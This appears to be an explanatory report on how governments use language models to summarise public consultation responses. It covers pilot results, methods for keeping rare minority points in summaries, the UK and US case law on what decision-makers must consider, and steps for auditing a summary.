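RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025) describes a pilot that Xinyu Fu, a planning researcher at the University of Waikato, ran with Hamilton City Council. Six planners had spent three to four weeks entering and summarising submissions on a plan for denser housing, and three people had reviewed their work. In November 2023, Fu's team gave 1,982 of those submissions to GPT-4 and compared its summaries and the planners' with the original submissions.

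GPT-4 accurately summarised people's reasons in 87% of cases and the decision they wanted in 86%. Human planners wrote more precise summaries, but GPT-4 was better at identifying whether a submission supported or opposed the plan, with an accuracy of 82%.

At 87% accuracy, about 250 submissions had an inadequate summary of their reasons. Fu's team thought most of the weak summaries were too vague rather than plainly wrong. For example, one person wanted the council to delete a particular requirement for terraced housing, but GPT-4 wrote about housing types in general.

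Local knowledge explained some of the differences. GPT-4 classified several angry submissions as opposition, although the writers supported the change and were angry about the existing situation. Planners who knew the plan recognised this. But planners recorded no position for some people whose views were clear from the text, and GPT-4 classified those correctly.

Fu's team also gave 100 worked examples to GPT-4. The examples raised its accuracy at assigning planning topics from 64% to 87% but hardly improved its summaries. The basic run took 4.2 hours and cost US$13. The team estimated that using the model could save a council 89% to 93% of its planners' time, after allowing for people to review the results.

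### Pasting responses into a chatbot

Both trials gave the model one submission at a time, but an official using a chatbot may paste in hundreds of responses at once. According to LOTI, Lambeth council in London tried this before building its own tool and found that large consultations did not fit into a single query. When staff split them up, the chatbot assigned themes inconsistently across queries, and some responses were missing from the analysis.

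Inconsistent themes make the counts unreliable. If the chatbot files four responses about ambulances under "emergency access" in one query and the other six under "traffic" in the next, the counts won't show that ten responses raised the same issue. Missing responses are worse because staff can't detect them by reading a fluent summary. Staff would have to number the responses and check that every number appears in the output.

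Lambeth's replacement sends the responses to a model in batches, with the same settings each time, and returns the results as spreadsheets. It can also apply a fixed list of topics to every batch. Consultation teams compared its results with their usual analysis and told the developers that it was useful and could save significant time. LOTI gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how many responses or rare points the tool still missed.

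### What human analysts leave out

When people rather than a model identify the arguments in consultation responses, they often read only some of the responses. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation received 22,821 submissions on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, in a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. A research company, Public Voice, used a language model to classify each one as supporting, partially supporting, opposing or unclear. Ministry staff then identified themes by hand in a sample of 939, or about 4%, and looked at another 605 separately.

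If the 939 submissions were a random sample, the sample had a 66% chance of missing a point raised by ten people and a 12% chance of missing one raised by 50. Andrew Royle, the ministry's deputy chief executive, defended the approach by noting that most submissions made many similar points. That is a good reason to expect the sample to contain the common arguments, but not the rare ones. The ministry gave its minister the resulting summary on 19 March 2025, according to a letter from the Ministry for Regulation (2025).

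A fairly poor model could have done better here. If it read every submission and had a 50% chance of identifying the point in each of the ten that made it, it would miss all ten about once in a thousand times, provided its errors were independent. They might not be, because a model could file the point under a broader theme every time, whereas different analysts may make different mistakes.

Whether governments sample submissions or read them all also depends on the resources they choose to provide. Eddie Clark, a public law lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, told RNZ that staff had read and processed more than 100,000 submissions on a 2021 bill to ban conversion practices. He thinks the problem is that governments deny staff the time and money to do this again.

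Fu told RNZ that people who read everything still miss things through fatigue, boredom or bias towards particular viewpoints, and that a well-instructed model is more consistent. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. In the British tests, advisers skipped some responses and reviewers often disagreed about themes. In Hamilton, when a submission gave no obvious reason, some planners repeated the person's request as the reason and others left the field blank.

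None of this shows how often a finished human summary of a consultation omits a rare view. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that most human-written summaries of Amazon reviews gave too little space to at least one group. But their test was strict, and the writers were not consultation analysts.

Most comparisons can't fill this gap because they treat the human answer as correct. If a planner overlooks the ambulance route and a model reports it, the model loses points on a score based on agreement with the planner. Fu's team partly avoided this problem by going back to the original submissions, which revealed the planners' errors about people's positions. Measuring omissions in a whole report would also require someone to list the rare points in the responses before seeing either the staff's report or the model's.

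### When staff and a model both read the responses

Governments usually promise that people will check the model's work, so the relevant comparison is between staff with a model and staff without one. There is much less evidence on this than on how a model alone compares with people.

Australia's government used AI tools to analyse responses to a consultation about regulating AI in high-risk settings. Staff still read every response, checked the AI output against the originals and compared it with an analysis done without AI, according to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026). The entry reports that staff identified themes more efficiently, but gives no figures for time saved or for how many of the respondents' points the AI output captured. It also lists difficulties, including software faults, unpredictable costs and overly general output.

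Nelson City Council in New Zealand took a similar approach with 1,505 submissions to its long-term plan. A tool from a local company counted views for and against and wrote a summary, which staff used for the first draft of their report to councillors. Staff and councillors also read every submission, which is a strong safeguard against losing a point entirely, although the tool's summary could still influence which points staff put first.

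In a letter to a civil liberties group, New Zealand's Ministry of Transport (2024) described a pilot of Microsoft's Copilot on two consultations. Staff and Copilot both analysed the submissions, so the pilot could show what each missed. One consultation was on a new rule on speed limits and the other on a draft policy statement on land transport. For the policy statement, staff finished their analysis before Copilot started, so its output could not have influenced them. In the largest tests of Consult, by contrast, Consult's output could have influenced the reviewers. The letter contains no results because the ministry was still testing when it wrote it in August 2024.

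Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a trial of three models on public consultations, with the New Zealand ministries responsible for business, education and primary industries. In a letter, the business ministry, MBIE (2025), says it has also used Copilot to help summarise key themes from agencies and external consultations.

Some researchers suggest using models to check human analysis, rather than the reverse. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University quoted by the National Law Review, calls a "human in the loop" "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". She suggests bringing algorithms into a human process instead. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) likewise proposes using models to question human interpretations and identify possible biases. A team could write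 its report first, then ask a model which responses make points the report lacks. Staff could dismiss a false alarm after a few minutes of reading, but they may not notice an omission in a model's first draft. However, this approach saves no time on the original analysis.

### Official use in the United States and France

American agencies have long paid contractors to sort comments on proposed regulations. Cary Coglianese, a regulation professor at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls that the contractors would photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories (Government Executive, 2026). He thinks software now does this quickly and rather effectively.

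Clipping each point from a letter, instead of assigning the whole letter to one pile, lets analysts sort a single sentence about ambulances separately. A white paper from PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes a digital way to do this with comments submitted for environmental reviews. The method divides each letter or meeting transcript into sections that each express one idea, and a subject expert should then vet those sections.

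Agencies' lists of AI uses include tools under development to sort and categorise comments, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses a generative AI tool to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

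The French government adapted a language model to summarise proposed amendments to bills, and used AI summaries during work on the 2024 finance bill. *LLaMandement* (2024), the technical report on the model, describes the aim as producing neutral and accurate summaries. Amendments are much easier to summarise than consultation responses, because each one gets its own summary and officials don't have to decide how much space to give it beside thousands of others.

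The Trump administration has reportedly planned a more ambitious tool, SweetREX, which would identify regulations to abolish, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the plan, reports that each agency could decide whether people oversee or approve the work. An agency that chose no human review would replace a team with a model alone. Of these trials, the Hamilton pilot is the closest to that situation. The team's summaries there were more precise than the model's, though a current model might well reverse that result.

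## Methods for keeping small groups in the summary

Departments can change the prompt, the order of the steps, the evidence behind each claim, or the rule for choosing what goes into the summary. These changes mostly help views that a sizeable share of people hold. None guarantees that a short summary will include a point that ten people in 1,000 make.

### Asking for fairness in the prompt

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt, but general appeals to fairness seem to have almost no effect. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) put "be fair with your output" before requests to summarise eight Amazon reviews or 30 political tweets. GPT-4o gave too little space to at least one side in 55.4% of its review summaries without the instruction and in 55.2% with it.

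Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, told five models to "give equal attention to all speakers" when summarizing 50 European Parliament debates. Another model then reconstructed each speech from the summary alone, and the researchers scored how closely the result matched the original. A speaker whom the summary ignored would score near 0. Most of the models neglected people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and the instruction did not significantly change this. It also made GPT-5's summaries less faithful, lowering the fitted score for a speaker in the middle from about 0.42 to about 0.28.

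A more specific instruction works slightly better. Huang and colleagues asked models to work out how many reviews were positive and negative before writing. This instruction, combined with a request to think step by step, cut the share of unfair review summaries from 54.9% to 52.7% for GPT-4o and from 55.2% to 51.4% for GPT-4o mini. Giving the models the true counts worked best. A department that has tick-box answers or has already mapped its responses to themes can supply such counts with almost no extra work.

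However, these prompts are meant to produce proportional summaries, so a model that followed them perfectly would still omit the ambulance route in the road example from a short summary. Keeping it would require telling the model to include every distinct point and the number of people who made it, which neither study tested.

### Summarising each speaker, stance or cluster first

Cunningham and colleagues had more success when they split the task into steps. A model first made notes on each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then merged the notes. In a longer version, the model merged the notes under each heading separately before writing the final text.

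The longer version reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, partly by lowering the scores of those who spoke first. For Claude Sonnet 4, the fitted score rose from about 0.18 to 0.26 for a speaker in the middle and fell from 0.46 to 0.38 for the first speaker. With about 25 speeches in an average debate, the method takes around 30 requests to the model instead of one. Left-of-centre parties still fared better under the longer version, and people who spoke languages other than English still fared worse, even when the model worked from official translations.

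Grouping people by opinion has had mixed results. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, compared a single prompt for a proportional set of statements with a method that clustered the responses and wrote one statement per cluster. GPT-4o then predicted, on a scale from 1 to 6, how well each person's statement represented them. Clustering did better on three sets of drug reviews, averaging 3.0 to 3.3 compared with 2.8 to 3.1 for the single prompt, but worse on comments from an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green, averaging 2.8 compared with 3.1.

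Aghaebe and colleagues combine opinions with a formula instead of a language model. One model records each film reviewer's verdict on seven fixed aspects, such as plot and pacing. The formula finds the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the reviewers as a whole, and another model puts those verdicts into words. A model judge gave a small Llama model's summaries 6.9 out of 10 for coverage with this method, up from 1.5 when the model combined the reviews itself. GPT-5's coverage score hardly changed, and its score for showing disagreement fell from 6.7 to 5.1. A department with a strong model therefore has little to gain. The method also leaves out any point that fits none of the fixed aspects.

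A program can also use groups to choose which responses the model reads. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a method that samples opinions from each category before prompting, and reports lower costs and better balance than ordinary summarisation. But this protects only labelled categories. If the ambulance route has no label, a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 road responses has a 35% chance of including none of the ten about the route.

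Separate summaries give a small group a larger share. If the council groups the ten ambulance responses with the 250 opponents and gives that side six sentences of its own, the ambulance route's strictly proportional share rises almost fourfold, from 0.06 to 0.23 of a sentence, which is still too little to justify a full sentence.

### Attaching quotations and counts

Quotations beside each claim, like the links in Talk to the City, let readers check whether the input supports the claim, but not whether the summary leaves out other views. Cunningham and colleagues included two or three quotations in their notes on each speech, but did not test what the quotations added.

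Counts help small groups more, because a summary that gives them can include a rare point without misleading readers about how common it is. Links between claims and responses can also help staff find what the summary left out. If the software records which responses support each sentence, staff can list the responses that support none. In the road example, that list would contain 50 responses, including all ten about ambulances, and one person could read them all. This requires an extra matching step for every response, and as in theme mapping, loose matches can hide omissions.

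### Choosing real responses

A department can also publish extracts in respondents' own words instead of writing new text. Mahajan's extracts from the Canadian responses were as long as the official summaries but did better at representing the people who were represented worst. Extracts can repeat one another, though, and read awkwardly side by side.

The result depends on the selection rule. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) distinguishes proportional rules, which give each group places in proportion to its size, from diversity rules, which aim to maximize the number of people who approve of at least one selected idea. In the road example, a proportional rule would give all five places to supporters and opponents. If all the supporters approve of the same quotation, a diversity rule would need only four places to cover everyone, including one for the ambulance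 route. But in a real consultation with dozens of views, larger groups would usually fill the places first.

A formal guarantee can also be weaker than it sounds. Justified representation, a standard from voting theory, applies to every group of at least *n*/*k* of the *n* participants who all approve of the same opinion. It requires a list of *k* opinions to include something that at least one member of each such group approves of. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that two very popular opinions on a list of seven may be enough to meet this standard, in which case it does not constrain the other five.

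Outsiders can retrace a choice made by a written rule more easily than one made by a prompt. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a paper on choosing which arguments to show voters, warns of "silent narrowing", in which no single selection looks censored but some reasons never appear. The main difficulty with these rules is finding out who approves of what, which requires either votes, as on Polis, or a model's predictions.

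### Selecting or training for even coverage

Another method is to generate several drafts and keep the one that the least satisfied person would like most. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Generative Social Choice* with random groups of four people who had written about abortion. GPT-4o drafted statements and predicted how each person would rate them. Each statement's score was the lowest rating predicted for anyone in the group. A single draft scored higher than all four members' own statements 61% of the time, and the best of four drafts did so 79% of the time.

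Choosing the best of four drafts by predicted ratings requires writing all four and predicting each person's rating of each one. The gain may be smaller with real ratings, because the same predictor chose the best draft and scored it. In a large consultation, the least satisfied person may be someone whose response was off topic.

Developers could instead train a model to write summaries that score well on coverage. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests using its automated judge's scores as the reward, but does not test this. Those scores agree only moderately with human judgements, so the model might learn to use wording that scores well without improving its coverage.

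### Generative social choice

Fish and colleagues combined drafting, prediction and a selection rule in a method they call generative social choice. It produces a list of statements, each meant to express the whole viewpoint of one part of the public. For *n* people and *k* statements, it works as follows:

1. A model drafts statements that *n*/*k* of the people might strongly agree with.
2. It predicts how each person would rate each draft, and the program keeps the draft with the best support.
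3. The program assigns that statement to the *n*/*k* people with the highest predicted ratings and removes them from the pool.
4. It repeats these steps with the people who remain until the list has *k* statements.

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. "Balanced" means that each statement stands for an equal number of people, give or take one. A list breaks the guarantee if there is a group of at least *n*/*k* people, a statement and a rating *θ* for which two things are true:

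- everyone in the group would rate that statement at *θ* or higher
- everyone in the group would rate their assigned statement below *θ*

With 1,000 people and five statements, the guarantee protects groups of 200 or more. If 200 people would all give at least 5 out of 6 to "Close the street, but let ambulances through", at least one of them must be assigned a statement from the list that they rate 5 or higher. If the 200 think exactly alike, that statement satisfies them all. If their views differ slightly, the other 199 may be less satisfied. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger guarantee, that no such group would unanimously prefer another statement, is sometimes impossible.

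In August 2024, the researchers used the method to condense the views of 100 Americans on abortion into five statements. A second sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each one so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five statements in a single prompt. The equivalent figure for those statements was 78, so the method did only slightly better than the single prompt.

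The proof assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly, but GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) criticises this assumption and builds the fairness rule into each step of the model's text generation. Fish and colleagues suggest that participants check the list by voting on one another's statements as well as the model's. The organiser would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a neglected group large enough to qualify for protection.

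Working in small batches also weakens the guarantee. Fish and colleagues prove that with 1,000 people and five statements, no method can guarantee even the weaker, unbalanced standard if the model uses at most 160 people's opinions each time it writes. The proof relies on contrived opinions, but random samples can be enough when real opinions follow simpler patterns.

Boehmer and colleagues developed a version called PROSE, which works from ordinary text and replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. They tested each list against 100 alternative statements and counted how many showed that the list had treated a group unfairly.

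| Data | One prompt | Clustering | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, ratings evenly spread | 65% | 30% | 19% |
| Birth control reviews, extreme and middle ratings | 36% | 23% | 14% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 39% | 17% | 10% |
| Bowling Green comments | 13% | 37% | 5% |

PROSE got the best ratings every time, but GPT-4o supplied them, and the alternative statements came from PROSE's own runs. PROSE also required a lot of computation, taking 31 to 65 minutes and processing 10 to 25 million tokens (word fragments) for 41 to 80 people.

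### Why proportional guarantees miss ten people

For ten people in 1,000 to reach the protected size, *n*/*k* must be no more than 10, so the list needs at least 100 statements. In the abortion pilot, five of the 100 raters gave top marks to a statement from the single-prompt list that called for criminalising abortion in all cases, and rated their assigned statements lower. Their group was too small to have a claim under the guarantee and would have needed 15 more people.

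A word limit makes the problem less severe. Under PROSE's rule, ten people in 1,000 control 1% of the words, so a ten-word warning about the ambulance route would fit in a 1,000-word summary. But if 100,000 people respond and still only ten mention ambulances, the summary would need to be 100,000 words long to fit the same warning. The danger to patients is the same in both cases, so a rule based on shares is the wrong way to decide whether to include the warning.

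### A separate list of rare points

A department can keep a proportional summary and add a second list for points that matter however few people make them. The Department for Transport's "golden insights" work this way, and its pilots produced about 23 per question, few enough for an official to read. Each entry should give the number of people and say whether anyone has checked the claim. An entry might read, "Ten respondents said the closure would cut an ambulance route. The council has not yet asked the ambulance service."

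One objection is that such a list gives fringe views undue weight. Boehmer and colleagues describe nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would satisfy an unbalanced guarantee but could badly mislead readers about how the group divides, which is a good reason to keep the main summary proportional. A separate list is not meant to show how opinion divides, although readers may still remember a vivid warning better than the number beside it. The list should therefore include only evidence and specific consequences that officials can investigate. A lone respondent who simply dislikes the scheme does not need an entry, because they are already counted among its opponents.

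Enríquez and colleagues argue that no individual, bot or elite group should dominate a public discussion. A lobby would gain nothing by sending 500 copies of a letter, because entry to this list doesn't depend on numbers. But a single letter with a false alarm might be enough to get on the list, and a lobby could send 50 different ones. Staff can group those entries under the lobby's name and check the most serious first. A call to the ambulance service may settle one claim, but another may require a traffic study, so checking takes time.

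Someone also has to decide which points are consequential, and officials who favour a scheme have a motive to dismiss awkward ones. A 5% threshold also makes this judgement, because it treats every rarer point as unimportant without anyone considering it. A department can make the judgement easier to challenge by publishing its tests before it reads the responses. It could ask whether a point, if true, would put someone in danger, reveal a factual error in the proposal or impose a heavy burden on people who can't avoid it. A model can suggest points that meet these tests, but a named person from outside the policy team should approve each rejection and record the reason. If the council leaves out the point about the ambulance route, the ten respondents who raised it can see who made that decision and why.

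## What the law requires officials to consider

Courts in the UK and the US have for decades reviewed decisions that officials based on someone else's summary. In both countries, whether an omission matters in law depends mainly on how much the missing point bears on the decision, and much less on how many people made it. A summary that represents points in proportion to how many people made them can therefore still leave a decision open to challenge if it omits an important point that few people raised.

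### The Gunning principles

The British rules come from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. The judge accepted four requirements for a fair consultation, which the UK Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. Lawyers call them the Gunning principles, after the claimant:

1. The public body must consult while its proposal is still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
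3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes its decision.

A public body must consult if a statute requires it. The duty can also arise from a promise, from consistent past practice, or because it would be conspicuously unfair not to consult, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). A body that consults voluntarily must follow the principles too, but not every conversation counts as a consultation. *Public Law Case Update Q2 2025* (Laird, 2025) describes a case in which the Home Office discussed protest regulations with the police but not with protesters. The Court of Appeal saw this as practical engagement within the state, so the Home Office did not have to hear from the other side.

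Statutory duties to consult may be reduced. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds confirmed that the government was using AI tools to identify these duties as part of a review (Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Public Consultation*). If Parliament repealed some of them, the Gunning principles would still bind departments that chose to consult.

### What the person deciding has to know

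The Carltona principle, a rule from 1943, allows officials to exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name (FTB Chambers, *Government Powers*, 2020). But a minister or councillor who takes a decision personally must consider the consultation responses, though officials may read and summarise them first. David Wolfe, a barrister who has acted for claimants in such cases, argues in *Who needs to know what?* (2020) that the summary must not be so selective that it prevents the decision-maker from giving the responses conscientious consideration.

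The leading case on what ministers know is *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2005. Herbal medicine sellers challenged restrictions on kava-kava, partly because the minister had not known about certain research. A judge rejected the idea that a minister automatically knows whatever civil servants know. The sellers still lost, because a minister's ignorance makes a decision unlawful only if the law required the minister to consider the missing information.

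Three later cases show what can meet that test. In 2018 the High Court considered a decision by the London mayor's policing office to close 37 police stations. A local political party had suggested in its response that the office wait to see how new technology worked before closing the Wimbledon station, but officials had not told the deputy mayor about this suggestion. The judges quashed the Wimbledon closure for that reason and left the other 36 in place, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Decision to close 36 police stations in London lawful, Divisional Court rules*. The claimant's lawyers said that the same argument could have applied to the other stations, but there was no evidence that anyone had made it about them.

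In *Stephenson v Secretary of State for Housing and Communities and Local Government* (2019), a campaign group had sent the government recent scientific evidence on fracking and climate change. Wolfe, who represented the claimant, writes that civil servants told the minister about general opposition to fracking but did not mention the new reports. The judge ruled that leaving out the evidence was unlawful and quashed the paragraph of planning policy that the evidence related to.

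*West Dulwich Action Group v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025), a High Court case, is close to the road example. Lambeth council approved a trial scheme to keep through traffic out of a neighbourhood. A group of residents and businesses had given the council a 53-page presentation that included accident data and survey results. Two officers received it by email, but neither of them wrote the report on which the council based its decision, and that report did not mention it. The judge concluded that the presentation had played no part in the decision, which was therefore unlawful. (The case did not involve the AI tool that Lambeth has built for consultations.)

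The council argued that it had already answered a residents' association's letter on similar themes. The judge called that 12-page answer "commendably comprehensive" but found it insufficient because the presentation developed those themes with newer and more detailed evidence. A tool that filed both the letter and the presentation under "traffic and safety" would have counted them correctly but lost the new evidence that made the presentation legally important.

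About two-thirds of respondents to an earlier consultation on the scheme said they were unhappy or very unhappy with it. The judge rejected an argument based on that level of opposition, noting that the consultation was not a referendum. The council could lawfully go against most respondents, but it had to consider the presentation.

A judge can find the consultation process itself unlawful only if something went "clearly and radically wrong". In a case about a road scheme near Stonehenge, the appeal judges saw no basis for questioning officials' statement that they had reviewed the responses (Estates Gazette's *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*). The judges asked whether the minister had missed anything obviously material. In judicial review, a court must also refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the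 same without the error. Laird reports that the Court of Appeal considers this threshold hard to meet. If the ambulance service had already told the council that its crews never used the street, the council might meet it.

### American law looks for an answer

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US agencies to invite comments on most proposed regulations, consider the relevant material and briefly explain the final rule. Courts have interpreted this to mean that agencies must respond to significant comments. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court described these as comments that, if true, would be relevant to the decision and would require a change to the proposed rule. An agency must answer even a single comment that meets this test, but it doesn't have to respond to statements of support or dislike, even if it receives thousands of them.

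The Supreme Court applied the duty in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). Commenters had asked whether an air pollution plan for a group of states would still make sense if some of them dropped out. The court blocked enforcement of the plan while the case continued, because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer.

American courts have been less willing to examine who read what. The starting point is the US Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in which the Secretary of Agriculture had capped agents' fees for selling livestock in Kansas City. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and had only talked to his staff. The court ruled that, if this was true, they had not received the full hearing that the statute required. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", but added that "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse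 the evidence first, as long as the Secretary then considered and appraised it himself.

That case concerned a proceeding much like a trial, and later rulings made it harder to use. When the dispute returned in 1938, it emerged that the Secretary had only skimmed the testimony for its general meaning, though he had read the agents' briefs. The US Supreme Court ruled for the agents on a different ground, that they had not had a fair chance to learn and respond to the government's claims. In 1941 it held that courts should not question officials about how they reached a decision. In *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA* (1974), a federal appeals court went further and accepted that a new commissioner, who had signed complex vitamin rules within two weeks of taking office, could rely on staff summaries of the objections and discussions with his staff.

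For a summary written by a model, the practical test in the US is therefore whether the agency answers significant comments in its published explanation, and it hardly matters how a comment went missing. If a model drops a significant comment and nobody notices, the explanation will contain no reply, and the commenter can show this by comparing it with the comment.

### When a model drops the point and nobody reads it

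Suppose the council in the road example gives its 1,000 responses to a model, no official reads them, and a councillor approves the closure based on the six-sentence summary. English case law gives little support to the argument that the council considered the ambulance warning because its software processed every response. In West Dulwich, delivery to two officers was not enough. In a 1997 planning case, the judge saw an air of unreality in a lawyer's argument that a minister knew the contents of a letter lying in his department's postroom. A response that only software has processed is in much the same position as that letter.

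The table applies these cases to four ways of handling the warning. No court has tested the last one.

| What happens to the warning | Who knows about it | Likely position in English law |
|---|---|---|
| The summary reports it and the councillor rejects it for a stated reason | The councillor | Considered |
| The summary mentions only "concerns about traffic" | Possibly an official | Open to challenge, as in the fracking case |
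| An official reads it, thinks it minor and leaves it out | The official | Lawful unless the point was obviously material |
| The model leaves it out and nobody reads the response | Nobody | Not considered, and unlawful if the point was obviously material |

One view is that a summary by software is legally no different from one by staff. The cases depended on what reached the decision-maker, and the summaries that failed in them were all written by people. The councillor needs an accurate account of the ambulance warning, whoever or whatever drafts it, and neither an official's tiredness nor a model's error excuses leaving it out. Staff also skip responses or read only a sample, so a rule that accepted their summaries but rejected a more complete one from a model would protect respondents less.

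The opposing view is that courts' reasons for trusting staff do not extend to models. The Carltona principle covers officials, for whom a minister answers, and Hughes wrote of competent subordinates. An official who leaves out a point has at least had the chance to judge its importance, and can explain that judgement in a witness statement. In the Stonehenge case, the judges relied on officials' statement that they had reviewed the responses. If only a model has processed the responses, no official can truthfully make that statement. Judges are also sceptical of computer models they regard as "black boxes", according to Civil Servant's *Part 6 Consultation*, an undated guide for officials.

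Software can produce a better record of coding decisions than people do. DSIT says that Consult gives a reason for each theme it assigns to a response, which few human coders would do 50,000 times. However, a reason generated by a model may not show what determined its choice, and there will be no recorded reason for a theme that was left off the list.

The first view is more convincing when a point reaches the decision-maker, and the second when it does not. A department that uses a model can largely avoid the dispute by having officials read every response, as staff did for the digital inclusion plan, but it then loses much of the time the model saved.

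In Consult's transparency record, DSIT acknowledged "legal and process-based concerns" about using AI while "preserving the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered". It gave no details but said the team was working through them with lawyers and departments. The wording is stricter than the case law in one respect, since none of these rulings requires a minister to read every response. It is still unsettled whether at least one official must do so.

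The Consultation Institute's *The cheapest Gunning principle to get right is the one most likely* argues that an AI analysis breaches the Gunning principles merely by failing to report a coherent view from a minority community. This is stricter than the case law, under which courts consider whether the missing material was important to the decision. The institute also sells training on the subject. Its position would still often be right in practice, because a community that a proposal particularly affects is likely to have relevant evidence.

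The most detailed legal analysis of government summaries written by AI concerns asylum claims. In Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), lawyers instructed by the campaign group examine a Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews. The tool produced inaccurate summaries 9% of the time in its pilot. The lawyers warn that such a tool may omit crucial facts and object that caseworkers can't trace the summary back to the interview. They also argue that the Home Office has a duty to investigate how accurate the tool is and how it affects decisions. Asylum decisions can put a person at risk of torture, so courts examine them more strictly than most policy decisions. Even so, a department that did not know how often its tool missed important points would find it hard to show that it had conscientiously considered consultation responses.

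As of December 2026, no British court appears to have ruled on a consultation analysed with AI, and there appears to be no official UK guidance on how much officials must read when they use it. The government's *AI Playbook*, first published in February 2025, requires "meaningful human control at the right stage" for AI in general. New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026) reported in May on a ruling that upheld police use of live facial recognition, which raises different questions from consultation analysis.

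### Equality duties

Section 149 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, such as disability, age and race. The Consultation Institute says courts expect this consideration to be genuine, informed and documented before the decision. It adds that an equality assessment with undetected AI errors may not be enough.

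A summary can cause a breach by making responses sound milder than they were. In *Bracking v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013), disabled people challenged the closure of a fund that helped them live independently. The minister knew that people objected, but officials' briefing had not conveyed how seriously many respondents thought the closure would threaten their independence. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision partly for this reason. A model that turns "I would have to move into a care home" into "respondents raised concerns about support" would leave a minister similarly unaware of how serious the effects could be.

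In the road example, 30 of the 100 disabled respondents asked for parking near the closure, but the six-sentence summary left this out. A councillor who relied on the summary would know less about the scheme's effect on disabled people than the council did. The council would have to consider disabled access even if nobody had raised it, so the consultation is only one source of the information it needs. The pensions evaluation of Consult found equal average accuracy for disabled and other respondents, but this does not show that a minister received this kind of information.

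### Disclosure rules

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Local councils are encouraged to do the same but don't have to. Each record describes the tool's purpose, model, human review and known risks.

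The standard has produced useful information about Consult, including the admission of legal concerns. But a record describes a tool, not its use in a particular consultation, so respondents can't learn from it which themes officials merged or how many responses anyone read. Records can also go out of date. DSIT's May 2025 record lists Consult as "pre-deployment", with a limited number of test users, but departments have since used it on live consultations. The record offers no appeal process, and the reason given is that Consult makes no decisions. Someone whose point is missing has to take it up with the department that ran the consultation. Publication is also uneven, and Open Rights Group found no record for the Home Office's asylum tools.

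Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more demanding. Federal departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it, publish the assessment, tell people about the automation and explain the resulting decisions. But the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions about particular clients, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. Officials used language models to sort responses to the AI strategy consultation for a policy report, not to decide individual cases, so the directive probably didn't apply.

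## How to audit a summary before it informs policy

An audit compares a summary with the consultation responses while officials can still correct the summary. It takes several steps because checking each sentence against the responses does not reveal omissions. A reviewer who confirms that the responses support all six sentences of the road summary will still not notice that it omits the ambulance route.

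### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

Before running the tool, the department should write down who will use the summary, for which decision, and which omissions would be serious. A council consulting on a traffic plan might list any danger to life, loss of access for disabled residents or factual error in the plan that respondents report. A summary that omits any of these should fail, however good its average scores are.

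The department should also set its pass marks and choose its comparisons before the audit. In Mahajan's first audit of the Canadian consultation, the official summaries scored lower than six random responses, but in the revision they scored higher than random text of the same length. An official who saw both results before choosing a comparison could have reported either failure or success.

The table applies the remaining steps to the road closure.

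| Step | What the council could find | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| People code a sample without seeing the tool's labels | The ambulance route is missing from the themes | A view that nobody in the sample holds |
| Check each claim | The summary cites a fall in accidents that nobody mentioned | Any omission |
| Measure recall for each theme | The tool counted only five of the ten ambulance responses | Errors in themes with too few examples to measure |
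| Compare groups | The summary omits disabled respondents' requests for parking | Losses that affect all groups equally |
| Rerun the tool | The ambulance theme appears in only some runs | A view that the tool loses every time |
| Ask respondents | The software transcribed "can't" as "can" | The points of people who don't reply |
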